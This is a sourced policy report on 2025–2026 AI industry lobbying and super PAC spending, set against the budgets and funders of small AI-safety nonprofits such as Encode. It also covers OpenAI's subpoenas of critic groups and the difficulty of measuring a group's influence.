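Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying the federal government in the third quarter of 2026, more than any other big technology company, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) lists the amounts those three companies reported for the same quarter. Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) provides the figure for Google's parent company, Alphabet, and Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) provides the older one for Andreessen Horowitz. The last column compares one quarter's lobbying with a $516,000 grant that Encode received in 2025.

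| Company | Federal lobbying in one quarter | Quarter | Multiple of Encode's grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $5.9 million | July–September 2026 | 11 |
| Alphabet (Google) | $5.3 million | April–June 2026 | 10 |
| Nvidia | $2.15 million | July–September 2026 | 4 |
| Anthropic | $2.11 million | July–September 2026 | 4 |
| OpenAI | $1.53 million | July–September 2026 | 3 |
| Andreessen Horowitz | $1.3 million | July–September 2025 | 2.5 |

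POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) puts the combined lobbying spending of Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI at about $7.5 million, up 61% in a year, but the three companies' filings add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the difference to accounting, since Nvidia reports under the tax code's definition of lobbying and the other two use the lobbying law's. That makes the companies hard to compare, but it doesn't obviously explain a $1.7 million gap, so the lower total is safer to use.

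Issue One counted 324 lobbyists working for Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI in the second quarter of 2026, including 111 for Alphabet and 86 for Meta. Encode's team page listed ten people that July, some of whom run operations and don't lobby. This 32-to-one ratio overstates the difference on frontier AI, because many of these lobbyists also work on other subjects. Nvidia lobbied on 6G networks and quantum computing in the third quarter, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*, and Anthropic lobbied on children's online safety and data centres' electricity costs. Public Citizen's larger count, which found that 3,570 federal lobbyists (26% of the total) worked on AI in 2025, is also too broad. Sludge's *AI Boom on K Street* (2026) notes that some of them reported only autonomous systems or data centres.

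OpenAI had only four in-house federal lobbyists in the third quarter of 2025, according to Legis1, around the time Encode had three full-time employees. But OpenAI's lobbyists included a former general counsel of the Senate Judiciary Committee, a former deputy chief of staff to a Republican senator and a former chief of staff to a Democratic representative. Encode's most comparable hire, Seve Christian, knows California's legislature.

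Company executives also have access that lobbying reports don't record. Issue One notes that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, all sit on a White House advisory council on AI. On 29 September 2026, executives from six companies agreed at the White House to regulate themselves through internal controls, board oversight and outside audits. President Trump called the deal "morally binding", according to Infobae. A nonprofit that wants audits required by law has to argue against this voluntary deal, which the companies worked out with the president in person.

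### State lobbying and advertising

Federal lobbying reports don't include what companies spend lobbying state governments. California collects its own reports, but these give a company's total across all the bills it lobbied on, so they don't show what OpenAI or Google spent on SB 53.

The sums companies have set aside for California elections are easier to see. Meta planned to put $20 million into a super PAC there and $45 million into another for state races around the country, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Google and Meta also back a super PAC focused on California's legislature, according to WUWM's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*. OpenAI (2026) listed the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition,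 a committee it sponsors, in a state filing.

Lobbying for or against a particular bill can cost much less than this. The American Innovators Network's 2025 campaign against AI regulation in New York cost a little over $300,000, less than Encode's grant. The Revolving Door Project's critical profile *Marc Andreessen* reports that in early 2026 the same network paid a lobbying firm $10,000, an amount a small nonprofit could afford, to press for preemption in Congress.

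Few small nonprofits could match the industry's advertising. *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025) reports that Build American AI, a nonprofit affiliated with the super PAC network Leading the Future, announced a $10 million advertising campaign for federal preemption. That is 19 times Encode's grant for one campaign. The super PACs' own ads often avoid AI. The Los Angeles Times describes a strategy, borrowed from the cryptocurrency industry, of running ads on issues voters already care about, such as immigration and economic opportunity.

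### What a ratio of 48 to one means

Leading the Future's largest backers are Andreessen, his business partner Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, together with his wife Anna. Andreessen and Horowitz have each given $25 million, and the Brockmans gave $25 million between them. The calculation for any of these gifts is:

$25,000,000 ÷ $516,000 ≈ 48

Each $25 million came in two payments of $12.5 million, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*. Each payment was about 24 times the grant.

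At the salary LASST offered for a lawyer in 2026, Encode's $516,000 grant would pay for about three people for a year, and one donor's $25 million to Leading the Future would pay for about 150. If Encode had spent its whole grant on attack ads against one candidate, Leading the Future could have used that one donation to spend 48 times as much in response, and it had two other donors who gave the same amount.

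However, the ratio compares one gift with one grant, leaving out the rest of Encode's budget and everything else the industry spends. OpenAI's lobbying, at its latest rate, costs about $6 million a year, which is only 12 times the grant. The money also pays for different work, since a super PAC mostly buys advertising and a nonprofit mostly pays staff. The ratio alone doesn't show that a donor who gives 48 times as much gets even twice as much influence.

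### Why the election totals differ

On 29 September 2026, Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* reported that AI companies, executives and investors had given over $180 million to super PACs and to "dark money" groups, which spend on elections without naming their donors. Gage cites a tracker run by the news site Transformer, which put spending by AI-focused super PACs at $72.3 million by 6 November.

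The larger figure measures what donors gave, and the smaller one what super PACs spent on supporting or opposing federal candidates. Several kinds of money are in the first total but not the second:

- money that a super PAC has saved for later or spent on staff and consultants;
- gifts to nonprofits such as Public First Action, some of which donors have barred from use in elections;
- money for state races, which don't fall under federal election reporting.

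The three $25 million gifts to Leading the Future, the $40 million Anthropic gave to Public First Action and the $65 million Meta planned for state races add up to exactly $180 million. The Center also names other donors, so the match may be partly a coincidence, but it shows that both totals can easily be right.

In April 2026, Leading the Future said that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). But Citation Needed later counted $80.8 million in federal filings. Some of the difference may be undisclosed gifts to Build American AI, and some may be pledges that donors never paid. Brockman backed out of giving another $25 million in September, according to a New York Times report cited in Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future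 AI Super PAC* (2026), the network also routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, which a watchdog says breaks federal disclosure rules.

The tracker also seems to have missed some of the network's spending. It attributes $27.9 million to all the super PACs on the industry's side, while Citation Needed reports that Leading the Future's network alone spent $37.3 million across 50 races. The higher figure fits better with other reports. WUWM reported that the network had spent $23.5 million by mid-June, and Bot Mutiny gives $7.4 million for general election races by 26 October, which together already come to almost $31 million. The reports that super PACs had to file by 3 December should resolve the discrepancy.

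MAGA Inc., a super PAC aligned with President Trump, spent $471 million between January and 23 November 2026, according to its *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026). That is over six times the tracker's total for all AI super PACs. Brockman had given MAGA Inc. $25 million in September 2025, according to Schouten's *Trump's super PAC builds a nearly $300 million cash stockpile* (2026). The gift probably improved his standing with the administration, but a tracker of AI super PACs doesn't count it.

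### Money on the side of stricter rules

According to the tracker, super PACs that favour stricter rules had spent $44.4 million by 6 November, against $27.9 million on the other side. If Citation Needed's figure for Leading the Future is right, the lead shrinks from $16.5 million to about $7 million. Either lead contradicts what Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO in October, that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

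Much of the money for stricter rules also comes from the AI industry. Anthropic gave its $40 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit tied to three super PACs, one backing Democrats, one backing Republicans and one bipartisan. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the money on elections, so the $40 million shouldn't be added to the $44.4 million. But the condition may not change much in practice, because using Anthropic's money for policy work frees more of the nonprofit's other money for campaigns. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million directly to the super PACs.

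Company employees also give directly to candidates. Transformer's *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms* found that Anthropic employees had given more than $880,000 by the end of March 2026 and OpenAI employees more than $300,000. Many of the largest OpenAI donors appear to work on safety, so they were probably funding opponents of the side their company's president had funded. A person may give a candidate only $7,000 for a primary and general election combined, but the candidate decides how to spend it. Candidates don't control super PAC money, and part of it pays the super PAC's own staff.

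Other groups that spent on the same side as Public First see the problem differently. Guardrails Alliance, funded by AI workers and teachers' unions, and Tomorrow Together, led by Democratic campaigners, are among those Gage calls AI populists. They want to make the industry's money a political liability for any candidate who takes it.

None of these groups is a small policy nonprofit. As charities, LASST and The Midas Project couldn't have taken part. The $44.4 million is about 86 times Encode's 2025 grant, and none of it paid for a bill draft or a court brief. These groups and the policy nonprofits do overlap in places. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, for example, also speaks for Public First. But when a company says well-funded opponents are attacking it, the description fits Public First much better than Encode.

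### The Bores primary

Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, ran for an open House seat in Manhattan, where the Democratic primary would almost certainly decide the winner. Leading the Future made him its first target. Transformer reported initial spending of $118,350 in late 2025, and by Citation Needed's count the network eventually spent $8.2 million against him, 22% of its total spending on races.

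Sledge found that Leading the Future and Public First together spent $21.3 million for or against Bores. If both counts are right, about $13 million of that supported him. A super PAC created by the cryptocurrency investor Chris Larsen added nearly $2 million. Bores therefore had more AI money behind him than against him, but he lost to Micah Lasher in June.

It's hard to tell how either side's money affected the race. WUWM reported before the vote that the ads seemed mainly to have made Bores better known in a crowded field, and Bores said the spending had drawn more attention to AI as an issue. The support may also have hurt him, since Transformer notes that opponents used it to accuse him of being beholden to billionaires. Leading the Future got the result it wanted, but many other things affect the outcome of a local race.

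The attack may have had more effect on people who weren't running. Molly White, an independent researcher who criticises the technology industry, told WUWM that one junior member of Congress would have little effect on AI law, and that such spending is largely a message to other candidates. A state legislator considering a frontier AI bill now knows that the last legislator to carry one faced $8.2 million of opposition. A small nonprofit can write the bill for that legislator but can't protect them at the next election.

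### The general election

Both networks did well in the primaries, partly because they tended to choose likely winners. By July, Leading the Future had backed 28 candidates, of whom 25 had won, one had lost, and two were still waiting for their primaries, according to an article posted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Public First had backed candidates in 11 races, and only Bores had lost.

In the general election, Leading the Future mostly backed candidates in safe seats. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general election races. He quotes observers who thought the industry had realised how unpopular it was. Leading the Future still backed candidates in three competitive races, according to Gage, and all three lost. The most expensive was the South Carolina Senate race, where by Citation Needed's count it spent $5.2 million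 on the Republican Darline Graham. But in a Florida House race, its candidate, the Democrat Jared Moskowitz, beat Public First's candidate, the Republican Scott Singer.

The table sorts the candidates Gage names by party and result. It leaves out Leading the Future's winners in safe seats.

| Network | Democrats who won | Republicans who won | Republicans who lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Moskowitz | | Graham, Flint, Buckhout |
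| Public First | Rutinel, Poindexter, Brooks, Wiener | Ricketts | De La Cruz, Marques, Singer, Mealer |

No Democrat in this group lost. Predicting that every Democrat would win and every Republican would lose would have been right in 12 of the 13 cases. Knowing which network had paid for the ads would hardly have improved the prediction.

The Democratic wave, which flipped more than 40 House seats, makes the effect of the money hard to isolate. Suppose a network's ads shift the margin two points toward its candidate, while the national swing shifts it six points toward the Democrat. A Republican backed by the network who would have led by three points without either effect loses by one, and the ads look useless. A Democrat it backs who would have trailed by three wins by five, and the network can claim credit even though the candidate would have won without the ads. Separating the two effects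 would require similar districts where no AI money was spent, and the networks didn't choose their districts at random.

The same caution applies to the populist groups' seemingly perfect record. Gage reports that all 11 of their targets lost, but the list counts the Republican senator Jon Husted twice because both groups opposed him. Nine of the ten people on it were Republicans. The tenth was Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat whom Guardrails Alliance spent over $1 million to defeat. His loss is better evidence that such spending can work, because the national swing can't explain it, but it is only one race.

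Scott Wiener, who carried SB 53 and is one of the small groups' strongest allies, won a House seat with Public First's support. Under Hall and Deardorff's theory, he is the kind of legislator that groups like Encode can help most.

### What money buys that small groups lack

A large budget lets the industry work in many places at once. Leading the Future spent in 50 races and funded a group backing Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, a state where AI regulation is contested. Meta could use its $45 million to reach legislators in any state that considers a bill. If ten states took up frontier AI bills in the same month, Encode would have to choose which states to help in person and send the others a draft and a letter.

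The industry also buys advertising, which lets it reach voters without relying on news coverage. Small groups mostly depend on news coverage, petitions and allied membership organizations. These can work well when the public already agrees with the groups, as it largely did in 2026, but they work less well on technical questions that few voters will hear about, such as who may audit a frontier developer.

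The industry's most lasting advantage may be its ability to wait. Leading the Future held $31.5 million in reserve in mid-2026, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026), and still had more than $20 million after the election. After losing the competitive races it had spent money on, it said it was committed to a "multi-cycle effort", with 2028 as the next test. A nonprofit that relies on yearly grants can't plan that far ahead with the same confidence. The Center for AI Policy ran out of money in 2025, before any of the three federal proposals of 2026 appeared.

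## Who funds small groups, and what happens when a company challenges them?

Encode's website lists seven institutional funders and mentions individual donors without naming them. Three of the institutions, the Responsible Technology Youth Power Fund, the We Are Family Foundation and America's Promise Alliance, mainly support young people, which fits a group founded by a high school student. The Archewell Foundation, Prince Harry and Meghan's charity, and the Heising-Simons Foundation give to a wide range of causes. Only the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund have AI risk as a main concern. Encode says it accepts no money from corporations, foreign governments or executives at top AI companies.

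All the money in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round came from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who led Anthropic's first major investment round in 2021. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $516,000 for Encode as general support, which Encode can spend on any part of its work. The fund had awarded $234,000 of this before the round ended. Formally, these are recommendations to Tallinn, and the fund warns that some may not become grants.

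### How the money reaches the groups

Twelve evaluators on three panels help Tallinn choose the recipients by estimating how much good each applicant would do with each extra dollar. Tallinn decides how much weight to give each evaluator, software combines the estimates, and he can adjust the final amounts. The method favours projects that at least one evaluator is excited about over projects that everyone likes a little.

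A grant can depend on very few people. One panel of three evaluators recommended $504,000 of Encode's $516,000 grant, or 98%. The six-person main panel recommended the other $12,000. One of the three evaluators was Zvi Mowshowitz, whose blog posts are a main source on OpenAI's later dispute with Encode. He was not a neutral observer, though the fund doesn't publish how he rated Encode.

| Group | Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2025 | Other public information |
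|---|---|---|
| Encode | $516,000 | Names seven institutional funders, without amounts |
| Secure AI Project | $520,000 | |
| LASST | $100,000, plus up to $50,000 to match other donations | |
| The Midas Project | None listed | Income under $75,000 in 2024 |

Secure AI Project did slightly better than Encode. The evaluators settled on $383,000, but the group had already received an early grant of $520,000, which it could keep. LASST had to raise $50,000 elsewhere by the end of March 2026 to collect the full match. The figure for The Midas Project comes from its founder, Tyler Johnston, whom The Verge interviewed for *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI — then the subpoenas came* (Field, 2025).

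### The complaint about a few wealthy donors

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, says that organisations linked to effective altruism form a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that pushes for tougher AI regulation. AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) describes effective altruism as a movement that tries to give money and time where they do the most good. Controlling the dangers of AI is one of its priorities.

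The fund's own figures support Sacks's complaint better than most of the critics do. In one year, Tallinn's money went to two of the three sponsors of SB 53 and to LASST, which had helped write Encode's court brief against OpenAI. The figures also list $772,000 for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which had sponsored SB 1047 with Encode, $371,000 for AI Lab Watch, which criticised OpenAI's safety framework, and $783,000 for the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. A legislator or reporter who hears from several of these groups may count them as separate voices. This can happen without secret coordination, because a donor can pick groups that already agree with him.

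Some of their aims also suit Anthropic. Tallinn, who had invested in Anthropic, helped pay for the campaign for SB 53, a law that Anthropic endorsed and its main rival, OpenAI, tried to weaken.

Several critics have made parts of this argument. The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* presents Encode's funding as evidence of a premeditated campaign. Encode gave organisational support to Pacing the Frontier, a July 2026 open letter in which 1,300 employees of American AI labs asked the government to slow down automated AI development. The article makes at least one factual error, saying that Tallinn leads the Future of Life Institute. Field lists Max Tegmark as the institute's president and Anthony Aguirre as its executive director.

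Substack writer Kevin Bass makes a similar charge about Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, supplied most of the money that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given away. They also put Anthropic shares into a nonprofit. According to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*, the stake could be worth more than $7 billion. Bass argues that warnings about AI raise the value of the shares, which then help fund the organisations that issue the warnings. Moskovitz replied that the shares are all in his foundation and bring him no personal benefit. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said the shares didn't literally go to his organisation. Encode doesn't list Coefficient Giving as a funder, though Secure AI Project's founder, Nick Beckstead, used to make grants at Coefficient Giving.

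Humans First, a group that campaigns among conservatives, is easier to accuse of false independence. The Dossier, a newsletter hostile to the movement, calls the group fake grassroots because staff of the Center for AI Safety founded it, and says NBC News reported the same origin. Sacks and Elon Musk spread the story. Musk owns an AI company, so he has an interest in this dispute too.

### What the donors might want

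Prominent effective altruists reply that the movement has no leader and that its members disagree with each other. This answers the charge that someone controls the movement centrally, but not the complaint that a few people supply much of the money.

Tallinn's other grants are a better reply. The fund recommended $1.6 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt to the race towards superintelligence that would wreck Anthropic's business plan. In a partisan newsletter article, *The AI Bill Bernie Sanders Introduced Was Drafted in London*, Ji (2026) objects that ControlAI's only publicly named funder is Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first major funding round. But ControlAI wants to ban superintelligence, and funding it would be a strange way to increase the value of an AI company's shares. Tallinn's grants fit someone who is worried about AI and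 also owns, or once owned, part of a company that builds it.

The critics conflate whether the groups disclose their funders, whether the funders control the groups, and whether the groups' arguments are right, but each question needs different evidence.

Encode names its main institutional funders but doesn't say how much they gave, and a shorter notice on the same page leaves out both funders that work on AI risk. Outsiders know the size of Tallinn's grant only because his fund published it. Transformer, which is generally sympathetic to AI safety groups, has criticised Public First Action for hiding its donors, but it says groups that fund election campaigns need to be more open than those that argue about policy. Encode could still publish the amounts institutions gave without exposing individual donors. Doing so would have little downside and would be consistent with wanting AI companies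 to be more transparent.

There is no public evidence that a donor has told Encode, LASST or Secure AI Project what position to take. General support gives a group more freedom than money for a particular campaign does. But a group that expects to apply again next year has a reason not to annoy the donor, even if the donor never asks for anything. The best test of a donor's influence is a case where its interests conflict with the group's aims. Anthropic's draft federal bill of October 2026 may be one, because it would override parts of the state laws that Encode and Secure AI Project worked for. If they fight those clauses as hard as they fought earlier attempts at preemption, it will be hard to argue that they serve Anthropic.

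A group's funding doesn't affect whether its arguments are correct. Encode's claim about the duties of a Delaware company's directors, for example, rests on statutes that anyone can read. Funding matters more when readers have to take a group's word for something, such as how much it did to pass a bill.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

OpenAI used the courts to try to identify the nonprofits' funders. In April 2025, it filed counterclaims (OpenAI, 2025) against Musk, who had sued to stop its restructuring. It accused him of harassing the company and wanted to know who had helped him. The first page of the filing lists seven outside lawyers from two firms, more than twice the number of full-time staff at Encode.

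By October, at least seven nonprofits had received subpoenas, which are formal demands for documents or testimony. They were Encode, The Midas Project, LASST, the Future of Life Institute, the campaign group Ekō, the San Francisco Foundation and the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI). All had criticised OpenAI, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025).

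In August, OpenAI subpoenaed Encode and its general counsel, Nathan Calvin. A sheriff's deputy delivered Calvin's subpoena one evening as he was sitting down to dinner with his wife. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later said that deputies often work part-time delivering legal papers and that this one had phoned ahead. OpenAI also subpoenaed The Midas Project and Johnston personally. Johnston was travelling on 19 August when his roommate texted him that a man was at their door in Oklahoma with legal documents. OpenAI's process server ended up emailing him the two subpoenas, each 15 pages long.

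Kwon published the nine requests in Calvin's subpoena, which Zvi reprints. The table groups them by subject.

| What OpenAI asked Encode for | Limited to Musk and his suspected allies? |
|---|---|
| Any role Musk had in founding Encode, and any money from him | Yes |
| Coordination or communications about OpenAI with Musk, Meta, Mark Zuckerberg or the Future of Life Institute | Yes |
| Any role Musk had in an open letter to OpenAI | Yes |
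| Documents about Musk's bid for OpenAI in February 2025 | No, any other bid too |
| The name of every funder, with amounts and dates | No |
| All documents about OpenAI's governance and possible changes to it | No |
| All documents about SB 53 or its possible effect on OpenAI | No |

The demands to The Midas Project also covered all its funders and everything it had on OpenAI's governance, but not SB 53. According to Field, OpenAI asked LASST about two other California bills, SB 1047 and AB 501, which might have blocked OpenAI's restructuring.

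Calvin told Goldman that Encode had refused to hand over any documents and that OpenAI hadn't contacted it since. He said Musk had never funded the group or spoken to it. He waited until Newsom had signed SB 53 to tell the full story on X, because he didn't want the debate on the bill to become about Encode and OpenAI.

### Kwon's explanation and Achiam's doubts

Kwon called the subpoenas a routine step. He wrote that Encode had been among the first outside groups to file in support of Musk and hadn't fully disclosed its funding. OpenAI wanted to know whether a competitor was behind Encode. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*, Ann O'Leary, one of OpenAI's lawyers, wanted to know whether the groups' backers held large stakes in rival companies.

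It is reasonable to ask who funds a small group, and Encode's funding points to Anthropic more than to Musk. The requests that Kwon published don't name Tallinn or Anthropic, although the demand for a full list of funders would have covered Tallinn. Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015, which may be why OpenAI asked about it, but a gift to one of Encode's funders ten years earlier is little evidence of who paid for Encode's brief. The case against CANI was even weaker. OpenAI suspected a connection because CANI's chair lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place. The elderly couple who owned the house said they had named the company after the street's old name.

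Kwon also described The Midas Project as one of several "suddenly newly formed" groups that joined in after Musk sued. Johnston answered that the group had existed for 19 months and had never taken money from Musk, according to Futurism. By that account, it started around March 2024, five months before Musk's federal lawsuit but just after he filed an earlier suit in state court, which he later withdrew.

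Some of the criticism came from inside OpenAI. Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, wrote in a personal capacity that "this doesn't seem great" and that he was possibly risking his career by speaking up. He accepted that Musk was out to get the company, but he thought OpenAI could fight him with public facts and engage constructively on bills like SB 53 without using tactics that made it "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one".

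### What a company may demand from outsiders

In a US federal lawsuit, each side's lawyers can subpoena documents from people who aren't part of the case without asking the judge first. The documents have to be relevant to a claim or defence, and the lawyers must take reasonable steps to spare the recipient undue burden or expense. A recipient who objects in writing usually doesn't have to produce the documents unless the side that requested them gets a court order.

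Encode's lawyers objected to the subpoena, OpenAI didn't follow up, and on 10 October Kwon wrote that the time for collecting evidence was over. No court appears to have ruled on the nonprofits' subpoenas.

The closest thing to a ruling came on 29 August 2025, when a magistrate judge temporarily blocked OpenAI from collecting more evidence on Musk's bid and any part Meta had played in it (Koenig, 2025, *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*). The court was reconsidering its earlier permission after seeing how much OpenAI was trying "to drive through this opening". Calvin cited these remarks in his defence. They suggest that the judge found OpenAI's demands too broad, but they weren't about Encode. OpenAI kept seeking evidence, and the Future of Life Institute received its subpoena on 2 October.

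Michael Page, a former litigator who once worked at OpenAI, rejects Kwon's claim that the subpoenas were routine. He argues that filing an amicus brief doesn't make a group a party to the case, and that companies very rarely subpoena nonprofits for filing one. Encode's brief already stated who had paid for it. He adds that LASST, The Midas Project and Ekō had filed no brief, and that the groups shared a history of campaigning against OpenAI's restructuring. Page had worked with some of them on the Not For Private Gain letter, so he isn't neutral. He also leaves out that LASST had helped write Encode's brief.

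Page accepts that OpenAI was entitled to ask outsiders about Musk's alleged harassment, provided the requests were narrow and had some basis, so he and Kwon mostly disagree about breadth. Kwon says that "all documents" is standard opening language, which lawyers on both sides then negotiate down. Lawyers do work this way, but the practice helps only groups that have a lawyer. The request about SB 53 also included contacts with Musk as only one example of what OpenAI wanted. Taken literally, it covered every email between Encode and a legislator's office about a bill that OpenAI was lobbying the governor to change.

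The First Amendment also gives groups some protection against having to reveal their supporters, since people may stop giving or joining if a powerful opponent can learn their names. In 2021 the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that made charities report their largest donors to the attorney general. A request that a critic list every funder, with dates and amounts, raises the same concern.

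It is harder to say whether OpenAI meant to intimidate its critics. The timing looks bad because the subpoenas arrived while the legislature was considering SB 53 and two attorneys general were reviewing the restructuring. Timothy Lee, a journalist who says he has covered such cases for 20 years, had never heard of a company behaving like this, but he thought OpenAI might simply have hired aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them.

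OpenAI also pursued the same theory against opponents it couldn't hope to frighten. It subpoenaed Meta, which called the demand "overly burdensome" (Fortune, 2025). In April 2026 its lawyers told the talent agency WME to preserve its communications and disclose any work for Musk or for OpenAI's competitors (Jones, *OpenAI goes after Ari Emanuel’s WME in Musk legal drama*, 2026). That month Kwon asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to investigate Musk, claiming that he had coordinated attacks with Zuckerberg (Banker, *OpenAI призова главния прокурор на Калифорния да разследва Мъск*, 2026). OpenAI probably did believe that Musk was organising its critics, which explains why it asked about him but not why it needed all of Encode's documents on SB 53.

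### What the subpoenas cost

Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin estimated saved the group thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. A bill of $20,000 would have been about 4% of Encode's 2025 grant from Tallinn, but at least 27% of The Midas Project's 2024 income. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that searching a group's records and answering in detail would be quite expensive, and that asking a court to cancel the subpoena would cost just as much. He thought OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay.

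None of the groups has published how many hours it spent on the subpoenas. A group with three full-time employees loses a third of its staff time in any week that one of them spends on a legal demand. Calvin had to respond to his subpoena during the last weeks of the SB 53 negotiations, and he called it the most stressful period of his professional life. The Midas Project was in a worse position because Johnston was its only employee.

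Difficulty getting insurance may be the most lasting consequence. Johnston tried to buy cover for legal expenses afterwards, but every insurer turned him down. At least one cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. He concluded that the episode had made his group uninsurable. If another company threatened The Midas Project, the group would therefore have to pay its own lawyers or find free ones again.

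The demand for documents could also have put sources at risk. The Midas Project had published The OpenAI Files, a 50-page report that drew on confidential conversations with former employees. Handing over the documents would have shown OpenAI which former employees had talked. Even a demand that fails may make other employees hesitate to speak to small groups.

The subpoenas didn't silence the groups that received them. SB 53 passed, Calvin's account went viral, and Encode kept growing. Four months after the story came out, The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. But these groups had free lawyers, or a founder willing to fight in public. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that the subpoenas, along with the OpenAI Foundation's close ties to the company, have unsettled other nonprofit leaders. If some of them decided not to challenge OpenAI, there would be no record of it.

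### Depending on a few grants

A small group is more likely to run out of money than to lose a lawsuit. Tallinn's 2025 grant to Encode could pay its full-time staff for about a year, while LASST's unconditional $100,000 was less than the salary it later advertised for one lawyer. Encode might have received very little if a different panel of three had judged its application.

The total is also hard to predict. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to give between $10 million and $20 million in 2025 but recommended $34.33 million. In another year, the total could fall below the estimate. The Center for AI Policy, which ran out of money in 2025, isn't on the fund's published list of recipients, though the list doesn't show who applied.

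The fund has tried to make its recipients less dependent on it. Of the 2025 total, $9.7 million was in matching pledges, which the fund pays only if a group raises money elsewhere. This gives other donors a reason to contribute.

Much of the new money will probably come from AI fortunes. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* predicts that its two main channels will be the OpenAI Foundation and Coefficient Giving, a favourite of Anthropic's executives. Coefficient Giving is on course to give away $2 billion in 2026. Encode's rule excludes personal gifts from AI executives, but it doesn't specify whether Encode can accept an executive's money through a fund. It also doesn't specify whether the OpenAI Foundation counts as a corporation, given its close ties to the company. Groups that monitor AI companies will need clearer rules, or they may find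 that most of their possible funders have ties to those companies.

### Losing experts to AI companies

AI companies can also hire away the people a small group needs. Hashim's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* includes Celia Ford's account of several such moves in the first half of 2026. The economists Chad Jones, Anton Korinek and Alex Imas left universities for Anthropic's research institute and Google DeepMind. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, joined OpenAI. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, one of the twelve evaluators of Tallinn's 2025 grants, went to Google DeepMind.

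The median US professor of philosophy, political science or economics earns between $80,000 and $124,000, and an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much. The Anthropic salary is also well above what LASST offered for a lawyer. Ford thinks access, which a policy nonprofit can't offer, may be an even stronger attraction than pay, since people inside a company can see how it builds its models and makes decisions.

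Ford also worries about experts who stay outside the companies. Someone who hopes to work at an AI company later may criticise it less, even without an offer. The problem is the same as with a donor whose grant comes up for renewal, except that the pressure falls on individuals and no funding list would reveal it.

These examples are mostly academics, and there are no figures on how many people small policy nonprofits have lost this way. Some experts have moved in the other direction, such as Miles Brundage, who left OpenAI and later founded AVERI. But losing even one person is hard for a group of three. If Calvin had left Encode in August 2025, the group would have lost its general counsel while it was negotiating SB 53 and answering OpenAI's subpoena.

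## How can anyone tell whether a small group changed the outcome?

Encode lists eight recent wins on its website and no defeats. For four of them, it says it "helped pass" a law, which is almost impossible to disprove because even one letter of support helps a little. The list leaves out SB 1047, which Encode co-sponsored and Newsom vetoed, and the Utah bill it supported in 2026. Groups that close stop publishing such lists. *The Center for AI Policy Has Shut Down*, a post about one of them, says there is a strong case for putting the federal government first, yet Congress still hasn't passed a frontier AI law.

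A group changed the outcome if the outcome would have been different without it, but nobody can rerun 2025 without Encode to check. Several people can also each be right that a law wouldn't exist without them. For example, a bill might need a determined author, a willing governor and a workable draft written by a third person. But if two groups could each have written the draft, neither made the difference by itself, because the other would have done it, although the bill would have failed if both had dropped out. SB 53 had three sponsors and an experienced senator's office behind it, so some of their work was probably replaceable in this way.

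### Three ways to measure influence

*Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür, 2008) defines influence as an actor's ability to shape a decision in line with its preferences, and compares three ways of measuring it.

Process tracing follows the steps from what a group wanted, through its contacts with officials and their response, to the final decision. Reporters in Springfield did some of this when they found out who had asked for changes to Illinois's SB 315. Because much lobbying happens in private, a researcher may find no evidence for one step and conclude that the group had no influence, so strict tracing tends to understate it. Interviews can fill the gaps, but lobbyists like to claim credit and officials like to deny that anyone swayed them. The amount of lobbying is also a poor guide to influence, because groups may lobby hard to impress their members, or hardly at all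 if officials have already given them what they want.

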